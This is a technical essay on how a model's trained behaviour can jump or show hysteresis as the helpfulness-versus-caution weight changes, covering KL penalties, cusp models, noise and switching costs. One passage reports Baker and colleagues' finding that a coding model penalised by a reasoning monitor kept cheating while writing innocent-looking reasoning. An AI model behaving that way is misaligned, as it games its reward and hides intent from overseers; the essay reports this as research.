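For weighted sums, the converse is also true. If two policies with different scores tie for best at a weight between 0 and 1, the best policy must jump there. Its helpfulness never falls as w rises, so helpfulness must jump by at least the difference between the two policies' helpfulness scores. A developer looking for jumps therefore needs to check whether two different pairs of scores ever tie for best.

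The theorem does not limit how fast the best policy can change as the weight changes. The curve with p = 1.01 has a unique best policy at every weight, but helpfulness rises from 0.02 to 0.98 as w increases from 0.49 to 0.51.

### Multiplying the scores instead of adding them

Since jumps come from ties, a developer can sometimes avoid them by combining the scores in another way. Suppose the achievable scores lie on the line a + b = 10. A weighted sum jumps from one end to the other at w = 0.5. The developer could instead maximise the weighted product

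a^w × b^(1−w).

The logarithm of the product a^w · b^(1 − w) is w ln a + (1 − w) ln b, where a is the helpfulness score and b is the caution score. Gaining a point of helpfulness adds about w/a to this, and losing a point of caution subtracts about (1 − w)/b. These are equal when a/b = w/(1 − w). Since a + b = 10, the best policy has a = 10w and b = 10(1 − w), so raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 raises helpfulness only from 4.9 to 5.1. The choice of policy also doesn't depend on the units of either score. If a grader gives 20% more points for helpfulness, every policy's product grows by the same factor.

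The drawback of using the product is that it changes what the developer is assumed to want. An extra point of caution now counts for more when a policy has little caution, and a policy that scores zero on either objective is worth nothing. With X = (10, 0), Y = (0, 10) and M = (1, 1), the product selects M at every weight between 0 and 1, even though M scores so low on both objectives that it is hardly useful.

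The zero point of each scale also becomes important. If the developer adds 5 to every caution score, the best policy's helpfulness at w = 0.5 rises from 5 to 7.5. With a weighted sum, the added constant would not change the best policy.

Training also becomes harder, because standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of a total reward. A policy that tosses a coin between X and Y averages 5 on each objective, so at w = 0.5 the product of its averages is 5. But the product is 0 in every conversation, so the average product is also 0. The developer must decide whether to maximise the product of averages or the average product, and standard methods don't directly maximise the product of averages.

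The product does not remove every jump either. With the policies (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), the compromise (4, 4) is never best under a weighted sum, but it is best under the product from about w = 0.37 to w = 0.63. The optimal policy still jumps at both ends of this range because there are no policies in between. If the compromise is only (2, 2), it is never best under the product either, and the optimal policy jumps from one extreme to the other at w = 0.5.

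### How a KL penalty turns a jump into a slope

In language model training, the weighted sum is rarely the whole objective. Developers usually add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, and the reference policy is often the model as it was before this stage of training. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, p₀(y) the same probability for the reference policy, and S(y) the weighted sum that the response earns. The training objective is

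average of S(y) − τ × average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where both averages run over the policy's own responses and τ is the strength of the penalty.

The best policy follows from a small trade. Moving a little probability from response Y to response X raises the average score in proportion to S(X) − S(Y). It raises the penalty in proportion to τ times the difference between ln(p(X)/p₀(X)) and ln(p(Y)/p₀(Y)). At the best policy the two effects cancel for every pair of responses, which means that S(y) − τ ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) is the same number for all of them. Solving for p(y) gives

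p(y) proportional to p₀(y) × exp(S(y)/τ).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers knew the formula long before language model researchers largely rediscovered it. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability evenly, is the special case in which the reference policy makes all responses equally likely.

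For any τ above zero, the objective has only one best policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this by showing that the objective is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different policies always scores higher than the average of their scores. Two policies therefore can't tie for best, and by Berge's theorem the best policy can't jump.

The change can still be steep. Return to X = (10, 0) and Y = (0, 10), and treat them as the only two responses. X leads Y by 20(w − 0.5) points, so

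odds of X = reference odds of X × exp(20(w − 0.5)/τ).

If the reference policy gives both equally often, the chance of X is:

| w | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 12% | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 27% | 45% |
| 0.49 | 12% | 45% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 88% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 88% | 60% |

The chance of X rises from 10% to 90% over a range of weights 0.22τ wide. For any pair of responses, the width of this range is 4.4τ divided by the sum of the helpfulness gained and the caution lost. That sum is 20 for the switch from Y to X. For the step from (0, 10) to (6, 4), it is 12, so the range is 0.37τ wide.

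These widths depend on the scale of the scores. Developers often use small penalties. If X and Y score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a penalty of 0.001 leaves a range only about 0.002 wide, and anyone who varies the weight in steps of 0.01 will mistake that for a jump. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why reinforcement learning makes models less varied. Equal increases in reward multiply the odds by equal factors, so at a penalty of 0.001 the best policy effectively gives a single answer.

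A large penalty lowers the average score. At w = 0.6, X earns 6 points and Y earns 4, but with τ = 1 the policy still gives Y 12% of the time, so the average is 5.76 instead of 6. As with a constraint, only the frequencies of X and Y change gradually, and each user still gets one or the other.

### What the reference policy changes

The reference policy often favours one behaviour strongly. Suppose it gives X once for every 99 times it gives Y. X's score must then exceed Y's by τ × ln 99, or about 4.6τ points, before the two are equally likely. That happens at w = 0.73 if τ = 1 and at w = 0.52 if τ = 0.1. The range over which X takes over is as wide as before but lies at higher weights. If τ = 1, a developer who calculated a switching weight of 0.5 from the scores alone could see almost no change at w = 0.6 and think the calculation was wrong.

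As τ falls, the scores matter more and the reference policy matters less. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that if the penalty is weak enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the original model. There are two exceptions. If the reference policy never gives a response, the penalised policy never gives it either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that with a vanishing penalty, the policy concentrates on the best responses among those the reference policy supports. And if two responses have equal scores, their odds stay as they were in the reference policy, however weak the penalty. At exactly w = 0.5, X therefore has a 1% chance at every τ.

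GX-Chen and colleagues address the second exception by raising the reward of good responses that are rare in the reference policy until the formula makes them as likely as a common good response. In the example, adding 4.6τ points to X's score moves the even point back to w = 0.5. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, the method increased variety without reducing quality.

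The reference policy can also make a compromise common even though no weighted sum selects it. Suppose we add M = (4, 4), and the reference policy chooses M 98% of the time and X and Y 1% each. With τ = 1, M is the most common response from w = 0.14 to w = 0.86, and the one large change becomes two gradual ones. With τ = 0.1, M is never the most common, and at w = 0.5 it appears in about 0.2% of responses. A developer who lowers the penalty to get higher scores may therefore lose the compromise and make the change much steeper.

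All these figures describe the best possible policy, which a trained network may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that if a model can't represent the ideal mix of responses, a weak penalty will push it towards a narrow set of high-scoring ones. Its behaviour could then change more abruptly than the formula predicts.

### When randomness does not prevent a jump

The proof that the best policy is unique assumes that the score is an average over separate responses. Models from physics show that the optimum can jump when this assumption fails. Seoane and Solé treat energy and entropy as two objectives, with the temperature setting the weight between them. Materials undergo phase transitions even though entropy has some weight at every temperature above absolute zero. In the mean-field Ising model, a simplified magnet that they analyse, the disordered state is best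 above a certain temperature, and order grows continuously below it. In a related model with three possible states per atom, the Potts model, order appears in a jump. The energy in both models depends on how many atoms agree with one another, so it isn't an average over single atoms.

An AI developer could create the same situation by rewarding consistency. Suppose an assistant gets 2 extra points whenever two copies of it give the same response, and also gets an entropy bonus of strength τ = 1. If it gives X with probability p, the copies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At w = 0.5, X and Y score the same, so without the consistency reward the best policy would use each half the time. With the reward, the best policy strongly favors one response, and p = 0.98 and p = 0.02 tie for best. As w passes 0.5, the best policy jumps from about 2% X to about 98% X, despite the entropy bonus.

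If the reward for agreement is less than 1 point, the entropy bonus outweighs it and the change is gradual again. So before relying on an entropy or KL term to prevent jumps, a developer should check whether any reward depends on how the policy behaves elsewhere, as rewards for agreement or variety do.

### Small reward changes in long tasks

A language model builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studies how the best policy for choosing these tokens responds to a small change in the rewards. A small change in the weight w causes such a change. If w rises by 0.01, the reward for each action changes by 0.01 times the difference between its two scores.

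Xu first shows that the best achievable value is stable. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable value changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward change of 0.01 can change the value by up to 1.

The policy is also stable if there is a single best action in every situation, both for the current rewards and for all similar ones. Since a language model has a finite number of tokens, stability here means that the best choices don't change at all. The bound on values also implies that if the best action leads the next best by at least g points in every situation, no reward change smaller than g(1 − γ)/2 can alter the policy. With a lead of 1 point and γ = 0.99, this threshold is only 0.005.

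When actions tie for best, the margin is zero and an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make the optimal policy jump. Xu proves this by slightly raising the value of one tied action and working backwards to the rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ) times the increase, yet they make that action the only best one, so a policy that had picked another tied action must switch. Choosing evenly among m tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability has to move to the action that is now best. That is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten.

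This proves that some small change in the reward causes a jump, but not that a change in the weight does. If two tied actions lead to the same helpfulness and caution, they remain tied at every weight. Xu's ties are probably common in practice, since a reward for correct answers gives every route to the right answer the same score, but many of them may be unrelated to the trade-off between two objectives.

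Xu also describes small extra rewards as useful tie-breakers, citing a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that subtracts 0.0003 points for each token by which a response misses its target length. But a response that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, when a correct answer earns 1 point. That penalty is more than a tie-breaker, so the method's success in controlling length doesn't show that a tiny reward was enough.

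An entropy bonus restores continuity. With a bonus of strength τ, Xu proves that a reward change of at most ε moves no more than

ε/(2τ(1 − γ))

of the policy's probability in any situation. For a single choice between X and Y, γ is 0. With τ = 1, raising w by 0.01 changes each score by 0.1, so the chance of X can rise by at most 5 percentage points. The table above shows almost exactly this rise, from 50% to 55%.

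The guarantee is much less useful for long responses and weak bonuses. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, a reward change of 0.00002 is enough for the formula to allow a complete change of behaviour. The actual change may be far smaller, because the formula covers the worst case. But a developer can't assume that the policy will change slowly just because the objective includes an entropy term.

### Xu's experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model

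Xu tested the idea on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles both text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each group. Xu trained one model with this set-up, then trained another, slightly altering only the safety reward model. The two models differed widely on safety and human-values tests outside the training data. For a third model, Xu kept the original reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to label as safe or unsafe. This model also performed very differently from the first.

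Xu calls this strong evidence that a small change in reward can shift the policy. The experiments suggest that training results are sensitive, and the removed prompts are of particular interest because they lay where helpfulness and safety conflict. But the experiments don't show a discontinuity. Xu didn't measure how much the altered reward model changed the rewards, and a slight edit to the model may change some of them a lot. Xu also didn't vary any weight in steps, so a steep but continuous change would explain the results equally well. Because Xu describes only one model per condition, ordinary variation between training runs may account for some of the differences, although two different training programs gave comparable results.

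Xu trained the models with a KL penalty of 0.001. In the standard setting that Xu analyses, such a penalty makes the best policy unique, just as an entropy bonus does, so the best policy should have changed continuously. If the trained models did jump, something else must have caused it, such as the way the network learns.

Xu's other evidence comes from published work and has similar limits. In one experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised a coding model whenever a monitor reading its written reasoning caught it planning to cheat. The model often kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. Xu interprets this as an abrupt switch from open to hidden cheating, but concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown.

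## Modelling a learner that keeps its old policy after the best one has changed

A KL penalty can ensure that each objective weight has a single best policy, but a network that learns by small steps may never find it. A one-variable model is enough to show when such a learner keeps its old policy, when it switches to a new one, and how far the weight must move back before the old policy returns.

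### Two losses and one behaviour

Let x describe an assistant's behaviour, with negative values for cautious behaviour and positive values for helpful behaviour. Training usually minimises losses, so lower numbers are now better. Suppose the losses on helpfulness and caution are

f₁ = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − x and f₂ = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + x.

The last term lowers f₁ as the assistant becomes more helpful and lowers f₂ as it becomes more cautious. The other two terms are the same in both losses. Their sum is lowest at x = −1 and x = 1 and higher in between, so intermediate behaviour does badly on both objectives. By itself, f₁ has a single minimum at x = 1.32, and f₂ has one at x = −1.32.

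With weight w on f₁ and 1 − w on f₂, the total loss is

L = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − (2w − 1)x.

At w = 0.5 the last term disappears, leaving two equally deep valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 with a hill between them. The left valley is deeper below w = 0.5 and the right one is deeper above it, so a global optimiser jumps from −1 to 1 as w rises past 0.5. The trade-off curve is not convex between these points, because both losses are 0 at x = 0, while choosing x = −1 or x = 1 with equal probability gives an average of −0.25 on each.

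A local optimiser only follows the slope of the loss, which is x³ − x − (2w − 1). In gradient descent, each step subtracts a small multiple of the slope from x. Suppose the learner has settled at x = −1 with w = 0.5, and the developer raises w to 0.6. The slope at x = −1 is now −0.2, so x starts to rise, but it stops at −0.88, where the slope is zero. The loss there is −0.06, compared with −0.46 in the right valley. For x to reach that valley, the loss would first have to rise to 0.02, at the top of the hill at x = −0.21.

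### Calculating the fold points

The slope is zero wherever

x³ − x = 2w − 1.

Plotted against x, the left side rises to a peak, falls to a trough and rises again. The right side is a horizontal line that moves up as w increases. While the line is between the trough and the peak, it crosses the curve three times. The outer crossings are the two valleys and the middle one is the hilltop. As w rises, the left valley and the hilltop move towards each other, and they merge when the line reaches the peak. Once the line is above the peak, only the right valley is left.

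The weight at which this happens takes three steps to find:

1. At the peak the curve x³ − x is level, so 3x² − 1 = 0. The peak is at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58.
2. The height of the curve there is −1/(3√3) + 1/√3 = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385.
3. Setting 2w − 1 = 0.385 gives w = 0.692.

This is the upper fold point. The only other solution at that weight is x = 2/√3, so the learner jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. Swapping the two objectives reverses the sign of x and replaces w with 1 − w, so the lower fold point is at w = 0.308, where the learner jumps from 0.58 to −1.15.

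| w | Best x | Learner's x as w rises | Learner's x as w falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1.16 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| 0.40 | −1.09 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | −1 or 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.09 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.65 | 1.13 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

A developer who raises w from 0.5 to 0.7 and then regrets it has to lower w below 0.308 to undo the change. Going back to 0.5, or even to 0.4, isn't enough.

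The best achievable loss is continuous in the weight, but the local learner's loss drops abruptly at the upper fold point, from 0.08 to −0.67. Before the drop, it is higher than the best achievable loss. A developer who suspects that a model is stuck can therefore train a few more models at the same weight from different starting points and compare their losses.

A real network has billions of parameters, while the model has one variable. This difference matters less near a fold point, because the valley usually flattens in a single direction there, and the loss along that direction looks like the loss in the model. The resemblance is only local, so a developer can't use it to predict where the network will end up after leaving the old valley, or to determine whether the loss has two valleys.

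### How long the jump takes

Just past the fold point, the old valley is gone, but the slope where it used to be is still very small. Suppose the learner has settled at w = 0.65 and each step moves x by 0.01 times the slope. If the developer raises w to 0.70, the learner takes about 1,800 steps to reach x = 1 and spends most of them near x = −0.58. If the developer raises w to 0.80 instead, it takes only about 390.

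A developer who trains for 500 steps at each weight would therefore see hardly any change at 0.70 and might place the fold point too high. On the way down, the developer might place the other fold point too low. Lag in both directions makes the loop look wider than it is.

### A second control that closes the loop

The hill between the valleys comes from the term −x²/2. Giving that term a coefficient c makes the height of the hill adjustable:

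L = x⁴/4 − cx²/2 − (2w − 1)x.

The slope is now x³ − cx − (2w − 1). The curve x³ − cx is level where 3x² = c, so its peak is at x = −√(c/3). Its height there is

−(c/3)√(c/3) + c√(c/3) = 2(c/3)^(3/2),

and setting this equal to 2w − 1 gives the fold points:

w = 1/2 ± (c/3)^(3/2).

With c = 1 these are the weights from before. With other values, the loop and the jump at its ends change as follows:

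| c | Fold points | Width of the loop in w | Size of the jump in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.146 and 0.854 | 0.707 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.308 and 0.692 | 0.385 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.432 and 0.568 | 0.136 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.494 and 0.506 | 0.012 | 0.55 |
| 0 or less | none | 0 | 0 |

On a graph with w on one axis and c on the other, the fold points form two curves that meet in a sharp tip, called the cusp, at w = 0.5 and c = 0. When c is zero or negative, x³ − cx never falls as x increases, so there is one valley at every weight and x changes continuously with w, though the change can still be steep. As w goes from 0.49 to 0.51, x goes from −0.27 to 0.27 when c = 0, but only from −0.02 to 0.02 when c = −1.

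As c falls from 1 to 0.1, the width of the loop shrinks by a factor of about 30, while the jump shrinks by a factor of about 3. A developer who varies w in steps of 0.05 could easily see the jump at c = 0.1 but miss the loop, and conclude that there is no hysteresis.

At the other extreme, when c is above about 1.89, the fold points lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so no weight removes the old valley. The learner keeps its cautious policy even at w = 1, when caution no longer counts.

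A developer can lower c by penalising distance from a neutral policy at x = 0. A penalty of kx²/2 changes c from 1 to 1 − k, so k = 0.5 narrows the loop and k = 1 closes it. A KL penalty of any strength usually keeps the best policy from jumping, because that policy can mix cautious and helpful responses in any proportion. The learner here has a single x at any time, so it can't mix them and has to pass through the half-hearted behaviour in the middle. A network that can't easily represent a mixture may be in a similar position.

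The developer can also use the second control, c, to avoid the jump. Suppose the learner is at x = −1.16 with w = 0.3 and c = 1. The developer can lower c to −1, raise w to 0.7, and then raise c back to 1. The learner moves gradually to x = 1.16. *Catastrophe Theory* (Zeeman, 1976), the *Scientific American* article that made the cusp widely known, gives a physical example of this detour. Changing a liquid's temperature and pressure along a path around the critical point can turn it into a gas without boiling it.

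### Two rules for when a system jumps

When a system jumps depends on both the valleys and the rule it follows. Under the Maxwell rule, it jumps as soon as another valley is deeper, which here happens at w = 0.5 whether w is rising or falling. Under the delay rule, it jumps only when its own valley disappears, at 0.692 as w rises and 0.308 as w falls, so only the delay rule produces hysteresis.

Water can follow either rule. It normally boils and condenses at the same temperature, which Zeeman attributes to averaging over many particles. With care, however, one can heat liquid water well past its boiling point, or cool vapour below its normal condensation point. Physicists have used such superheated liquids and supercooled vapours to detect subatomic particles.

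Zeeman also built a device that follows the delay rule, a cardboard disk that turns on a pivot and has two rubber bands attached near its edge. The other end of one band is fixed to the board, and the experimenter moves the free end of the other. The disk settles at a position of least tension. When a second such position appears, the disk stays at the first until that one disappears, then suddenly swings round. If the experimenter moves the band back, the disk swings back when the free end is at a different point.

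The Maxwell rule fits a solver for linear programs, or a developer who compares every policy on a list. It also fits a developer who trains many models from widely spread starting points at each weight and keeps the best one. The delay rule fits gradient descent with small steps and little noise, provided each run starts from the policy the previous run reached.

If every run starts from the same base model, there is no hysteresis and neither rule necessarily applies, but the switch may still be in the wrong place. A run that starts at x = 0 ends in the right-hand valley whenever w is above 0.5. A run that starts at x = −0.5 ends there only if the hilltop is to the left of −0.5, which requires 2w − 1 > (−0.5)³ + 0.5 = 0.375, or w above 0.688. With that base model, upward and downward sweeps of w would both put the switch at 0.688, and every run with w between 0.5 and 0.688 would settle in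 the worse valley.

### Noise can end the wait

Neural networks usually learn from random samples of data, so each step is partly random. In the model, this means adding a random number to x at every step. The noise strength T is defined so that this number has variance 0.02T when the step size is 0.01. Its standard deviation is about 0.032 for T = 0.05 and 0.020 for T = 0.02.

Most of these random moves cancel out. To leave the valley, the learner needs a run of them that outweighs the slope all the way up the hill. At w = 0.5 the valleys have a loss of −0.25 and the hilltop has a loss of 0, so the barrier is 0.25. The average time to cross it grows as

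exp(0.25/T).

For T = 0.05 this factor is about 150, and for T = 0.02 it is about 270,000. Reducing the noise by 60% makes the wait about 1,800 times as long. A formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 also takes the curvature of the valley and the hilltop into account. It gives these average waits for a learner in the old valley:

| w | Barrier | Steps at T = 0.05 | Steps at T = 0.02 |
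|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 66,000 | 120 million |
| 0.55 | 0.158 | 12,000 | 1.3 million |
| 0.60 | 0.082 | 3,000 | 35,000 |

The formula is only accurate when the barrier is much larger than T, so the last figure for T = 0.05 is rough.

Suppose a developer trains for 100,000 steps at each weight. With T = 0.05, that is long enough for the learner to switch valleys even at w = 0.5, so the loop practically disappears. With T = 0.02, the learner typically leaves the old valley near w = 0.58 on the way up and near 0.42 on the way down. Training for 1.3 million steps at each weight narrows this loop to roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Because the loop's width depends on the noise and the number of steps, a measured loop is hard to interpret unless the developer reports both.

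This kind of loop is technically lag rather than true hysteresis, because it would close if the weight moved slowly enough. But perhaps nobody would train for 120 million steps, and a developer who trains for less will have the same problem as with true hysteresis.

If the learner has enough time, it moves back and forth between the valleys. The chance of finding it at a given x is proportional to exp(−L/T), the same formula as for a policy with an entropy bonus, with T in place of τ. At w = 0.55 and T = 0.05, the learner spends about 98% of its time in the right valley. With noise and enough time, the learner therefore follows the Maxwell rule, but with a gradual change instead of a jump.

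In real training, the noise varies across parameter space, so no single T describes it. As a rough guide, it grows with the learning rate and shrinks with larger batches. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which can leave a model stuck in whichever valley it is in.

### Switching costs

A global optimiser with no switching costs shows no hysteresis, but one that has to pay for each change of policy can. Take the policies X = (10, 0) and Y = (0, 10) again. At weight w, X earns 20(w − 0.5) points more than Y in each period. Suppose that changing policy costs 1 point and that the agent must recover this within one period. It then switches from Y to X only if

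20(w − 0.5) > 1,

which means above w = 0.55. By the same calculation, it switches back only below w = 0.45. At w = 0.5 it keeps whichever policy it already has, however long the weight stays there.

The agent still chooses the best option every time. Which option is best depends on its current policy, because only switching carries a penalty, so two agents facing the same weight can both act optimally while following different policies. An AI agent halfway through a software project might face such a penalty if a new approach meant rewriting its code.

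The gap between the switching weights shrinks if the agent has longer to make up the penalty for switching. Over ten periods at a constant weight, X's advantage counts ten times, so the switching weights are 0.505 and 0.495. The loop in the fold model doesn't depend on how far ahead the agent plans. A developer who can vary the penalty or the length of the task can use this difference to tell whether a loop comes from a switching penalty or a fold.

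Uncertainty about the future makes the gap wider. Suppose the agent follows Y, the weight is 0.53, and there are two periods left. If the weight is certain to stay at 0.53, X earns an extra 0.6 points per period, or 1.2 in total, which exceeds the 1 point lost by switching. Now suppose the weight will be either 0.63 or 0.43 in the second period, with equal probability. An agent that switches immediately loses 0.4 points in the first period. In the second, it either gains 2.6 points or loses 1 point by switching back, for an average gain of 0.8, so its overall expected gain is 0.4. An agent that waits gains nothing in the first period and switches in the second only if the weight rises, which gains it 2.6 − 1 = 1.6 points half the time, or 0.8 on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though the expected weight is still 0.53. With this uncertainty, the agent should switch immediately only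 if the weight is above 0.55, rather than 0.525.

Economists know this effect from companies deciding when to enter or leave a market. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a firm that sells at a randomly changing price and pays a cost both to enter and to leave. He found that the firm should wait to enter until the price is higher than its running costs plus the interest on the entry cost, which is the threshold a simple calculation gives. Once in the market, it should leave only at a price lower than the corresponding threshold for exit. The gap between the entry and exit prices was significant even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

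The gap lasts only if the penalty for changing policy applies even to small changes. Suppose a developer trains a model repeatedly, each time with a KL penalty relative to the previous model. This penalty is very small for small changes, so the policy keeps moving. With τ = 1 and w = 0.51, each run multiplies the odds of X by about 1.22, and a model that starts out choosing X 1% of the time reaches even odds after 23 runs. This is lag, although a developer who stops after two or three runs might mistake it for hysteresis.

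### Zeeman's dog

Zeeman used the cusp to describe animals with conflicting drives. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had suggested that a dog's rage shows in how far it opens its mouth, and its fear in how far it flattens its ears. Zeeman argued that when both drives are strong, the dog will either attack or flee, and that indifference, which would result if the drives cancelled out, is the least likely behaviour.

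In the fold model, the difference between rage and fear corresponds to 2w − 1, and their combined strength to c. A dog that is only mildly angry and afraid changes its behaviour gradually. If an enraged dog becomes more and more afraid, it keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly flees. A frightened dog that becomes angrier keeps cowering and then suddenly attacks. Predicting what a dog will do when both drives are strong therefore requires knowing which came first.

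Zeeman lists five signs of a cusp: two distinct modes of behaviour, sudden changes from one to the other, hysteresis, a range of behaviour in between that hardly ever occurs, and small differences at the start that lead to large differences in outcome. Zeeman advises anyone who finds one of these to look for the other four, but they don't have to occur together. Water has two distinct states and changes suddenly between them, yet it normally boils and condenses at the same temperature. Finding two modes of behaviour in a model therefore doesn't show that the model also has hysteresis.

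Zeeman concedes that the model describes the dog's behaviour but does not yet explain it. The rubber bands make the cardboard disk settle where their tension is lowest, but Zeeman had to assume that some mechanism in the dog's brain plays the same role as the bands.

### The dispute over catastrophe theory

In the 1970s, Zeeman and others applied the cusp, part of René Thom's catastrophe theory, to wars, stock markets, prison riots and eating disorders. In 1977, the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* that these applications relied on faulty reasoning and far-fetched assumptions, and that their claims were exaggerated. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), they used a model of war as their main example. They argued that such models only restate that sudden changes happen, and that simpler mathematics works better.

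The objection applies to part of the dog model. Zeeman assumes from the start that an angry and frightened dog has two likely behaviours, so reproducing them is not a success for the model. The model also predicts that the dog switches at different points depending on its history, which an experiment could refute. But this prediction requires the delay rule, which for a dog is another assumption.

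The economist J. Barkley Rosser later defended the theory in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 2007, but he agrees with much of the criticism. For example, Zeeman's study of unrest at Gartree Prison in 1972 measured tension by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits, and Rosser accepts that the variables were arbitrary and the statistics poor. Thom also conceded in 1983 that the critics were essentially right about the theory's practical weakness.

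Rosser also rejects Zahler and Sussmann's objection to Zeeman's model of stock market crashes. They had dismissed the model because some of its traders follow price trends instead of forming rational expectations. Such traders were unfashionable in economics in 1977, but they became common in financial models after the crash of 1987. Rosser also cites a study of trout in the Great Lakes that used a fold model to work out how to maximize the catch without collapsing the population. Rosser thinks economists should have dropped the bad applications and kept the method.

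For AI training, the most useful part of Rosser's paper is its account of when the theory applies. The system has to move downhill on some function, and time can't be one of the controls. Balasko, an economist who worked on such models, thought that few economic systems meet the first condition. Gradient descent on a fixed loss comes close to meeting it, since the developer chooses the function and the learner moves down its slope. This gives the theory a firmer basis in AI training than it had in models of dogs or prisons.

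Many training methods do not fit this picture, however. If two models train against each other, each one's progress changes the other's loss, and there may be no single function that both lower. The same can happen when a developer keeps updating the reward model in response to the policy. If a schedule raises w at every step, time becomes a control parameter, so the calculated fold points are reliable only if the learner can settle at each weight.

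### What a fitted cusp has to show

Zeeman's critics also complained that one can fit a surface to almost any set of points. Rosser replies that this objection would rule out every non-linear model in statistics, and that researchers should test a cusp like any other model. Statistical methods for such tests have existed since the late 1970s. Grasman's *Cusp-Catastrophe Model Fitting Using Maximum Likelihood* (2024) describes free software for one of them. The software compares the fitted cusp with a linear regression and a logistic curve.

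The logistic curve is the harder alternative to rule out, because it can be almost as steep as a jump. Unlike the cusp, though, it gives only one typical behaviour at each weight. Suppose a developer trains 100 models at w = 0.5. If about half end up near x = −1 and half near x = 1, with hardly any in between, a cusp will fit better. If they all end up near x = 0, there is no reason to prefer the cusp, however steeply behaviour changes on either side. The cusp should also fit enough better to justify its extra parameters, and a fair share of the data should come from between the fold points, where the two models differ most.

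Even a good fit is not evidence of hysteresis, because the method assumes that the data follow the long-run distribution of a noisy system, given by the exp(−L/T) formula. In that distribution, the system has had time to cross the hill in both directions, so its history no longer matters. Two groups of models at the same weight could also differ because of their random starting points. To find out whether earlier weights matter, the developer still has to compare upward and downward sweeps.

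## Checking the model against networks with a changing penalty weight

Weight decay offers a controlled test of whether real networks have two valleys, which the fold model can't show. This common technique adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared parameters to a network's error, so the two objectives are accuracy and small parameters. Raising λ lowers the weight on accuracy, w = 1/(1 + λ). An experimenter can change λ in tiny steps and, for the simplest networks, calculate what should happen.

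### A chain of equal layers

Suppose a network passes a number through n layers, each of which multiplies it by s. The input is 1 and the correct output is also 1, but the network outputs sⁿ. The total loss is

(1 − sⁿ)² + nλs².

A chain of n layers has n − 1 hidden layers, the stages between input and output. At s = 0 the chain outputs 0 for every input and has a loss of 1.

With n layers, raising s slightly from zero lowers the error by about 2sⁿ and adds a penalty of nλs². With two layers, both amounts are proportional to s², so the reduction in error is larger whenever λ is below 1. With three layers, the error falls by only about 2s³, so for any positive λ the penalty is larger when s is small enough.

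For n = 2, call the output y = s². The loss is (1 − y)² + 2λy, and its slope in y is −2(1 − y) + 2λ. This is zero at

y = 1 − λ.

The output therefore falls continuously to zero as λ rises to 1, where only its slope jumps. When λ drops below 1 again, s = 0 becomes unstable, so any tiny positive s grows and the output returns to 1 − λ without hysteresis.

For n = 3, the slope of the loss in s is 6s(λ − s + s⁴). It is zero at s = 0 and wherever

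s − s⁴ = λ.

Below a certain λ this equation has two positive solutions. The larger one is a valley in which the network works, and the smaller one is the hilltop between that valley and zero. They merge where s − s⁴ is highest:

1. The curve s − s⁴ is level where 1 − 4s³ = 0, so the output s³ is 0.25 and s is 0.630.
2. The height of the curve there is s(1 − s³) = 0.630 × 0.75 = 0.472.

A network that starts in the working valley and follows it as λ increases keeps a working solution until the fold point at λ = 0.472, where its output drops from 0.25 to 0.

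The best output jumps earlier, when the working valley and zero have the same loss. In the valley λ = s(1 − s³), so with y = s³ the loss becomes

(1 − y)² + 3y(1 − y) = 1 + y − 2y².

This equals 1, the loss at zero, when y = 0.5. Then s is 0.794, and λ is 0.794 × 0.5 = 0.397.

| λ | Two layers | Three layers, best output | Three layers, λ rising | Three layers, λ falling after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
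| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

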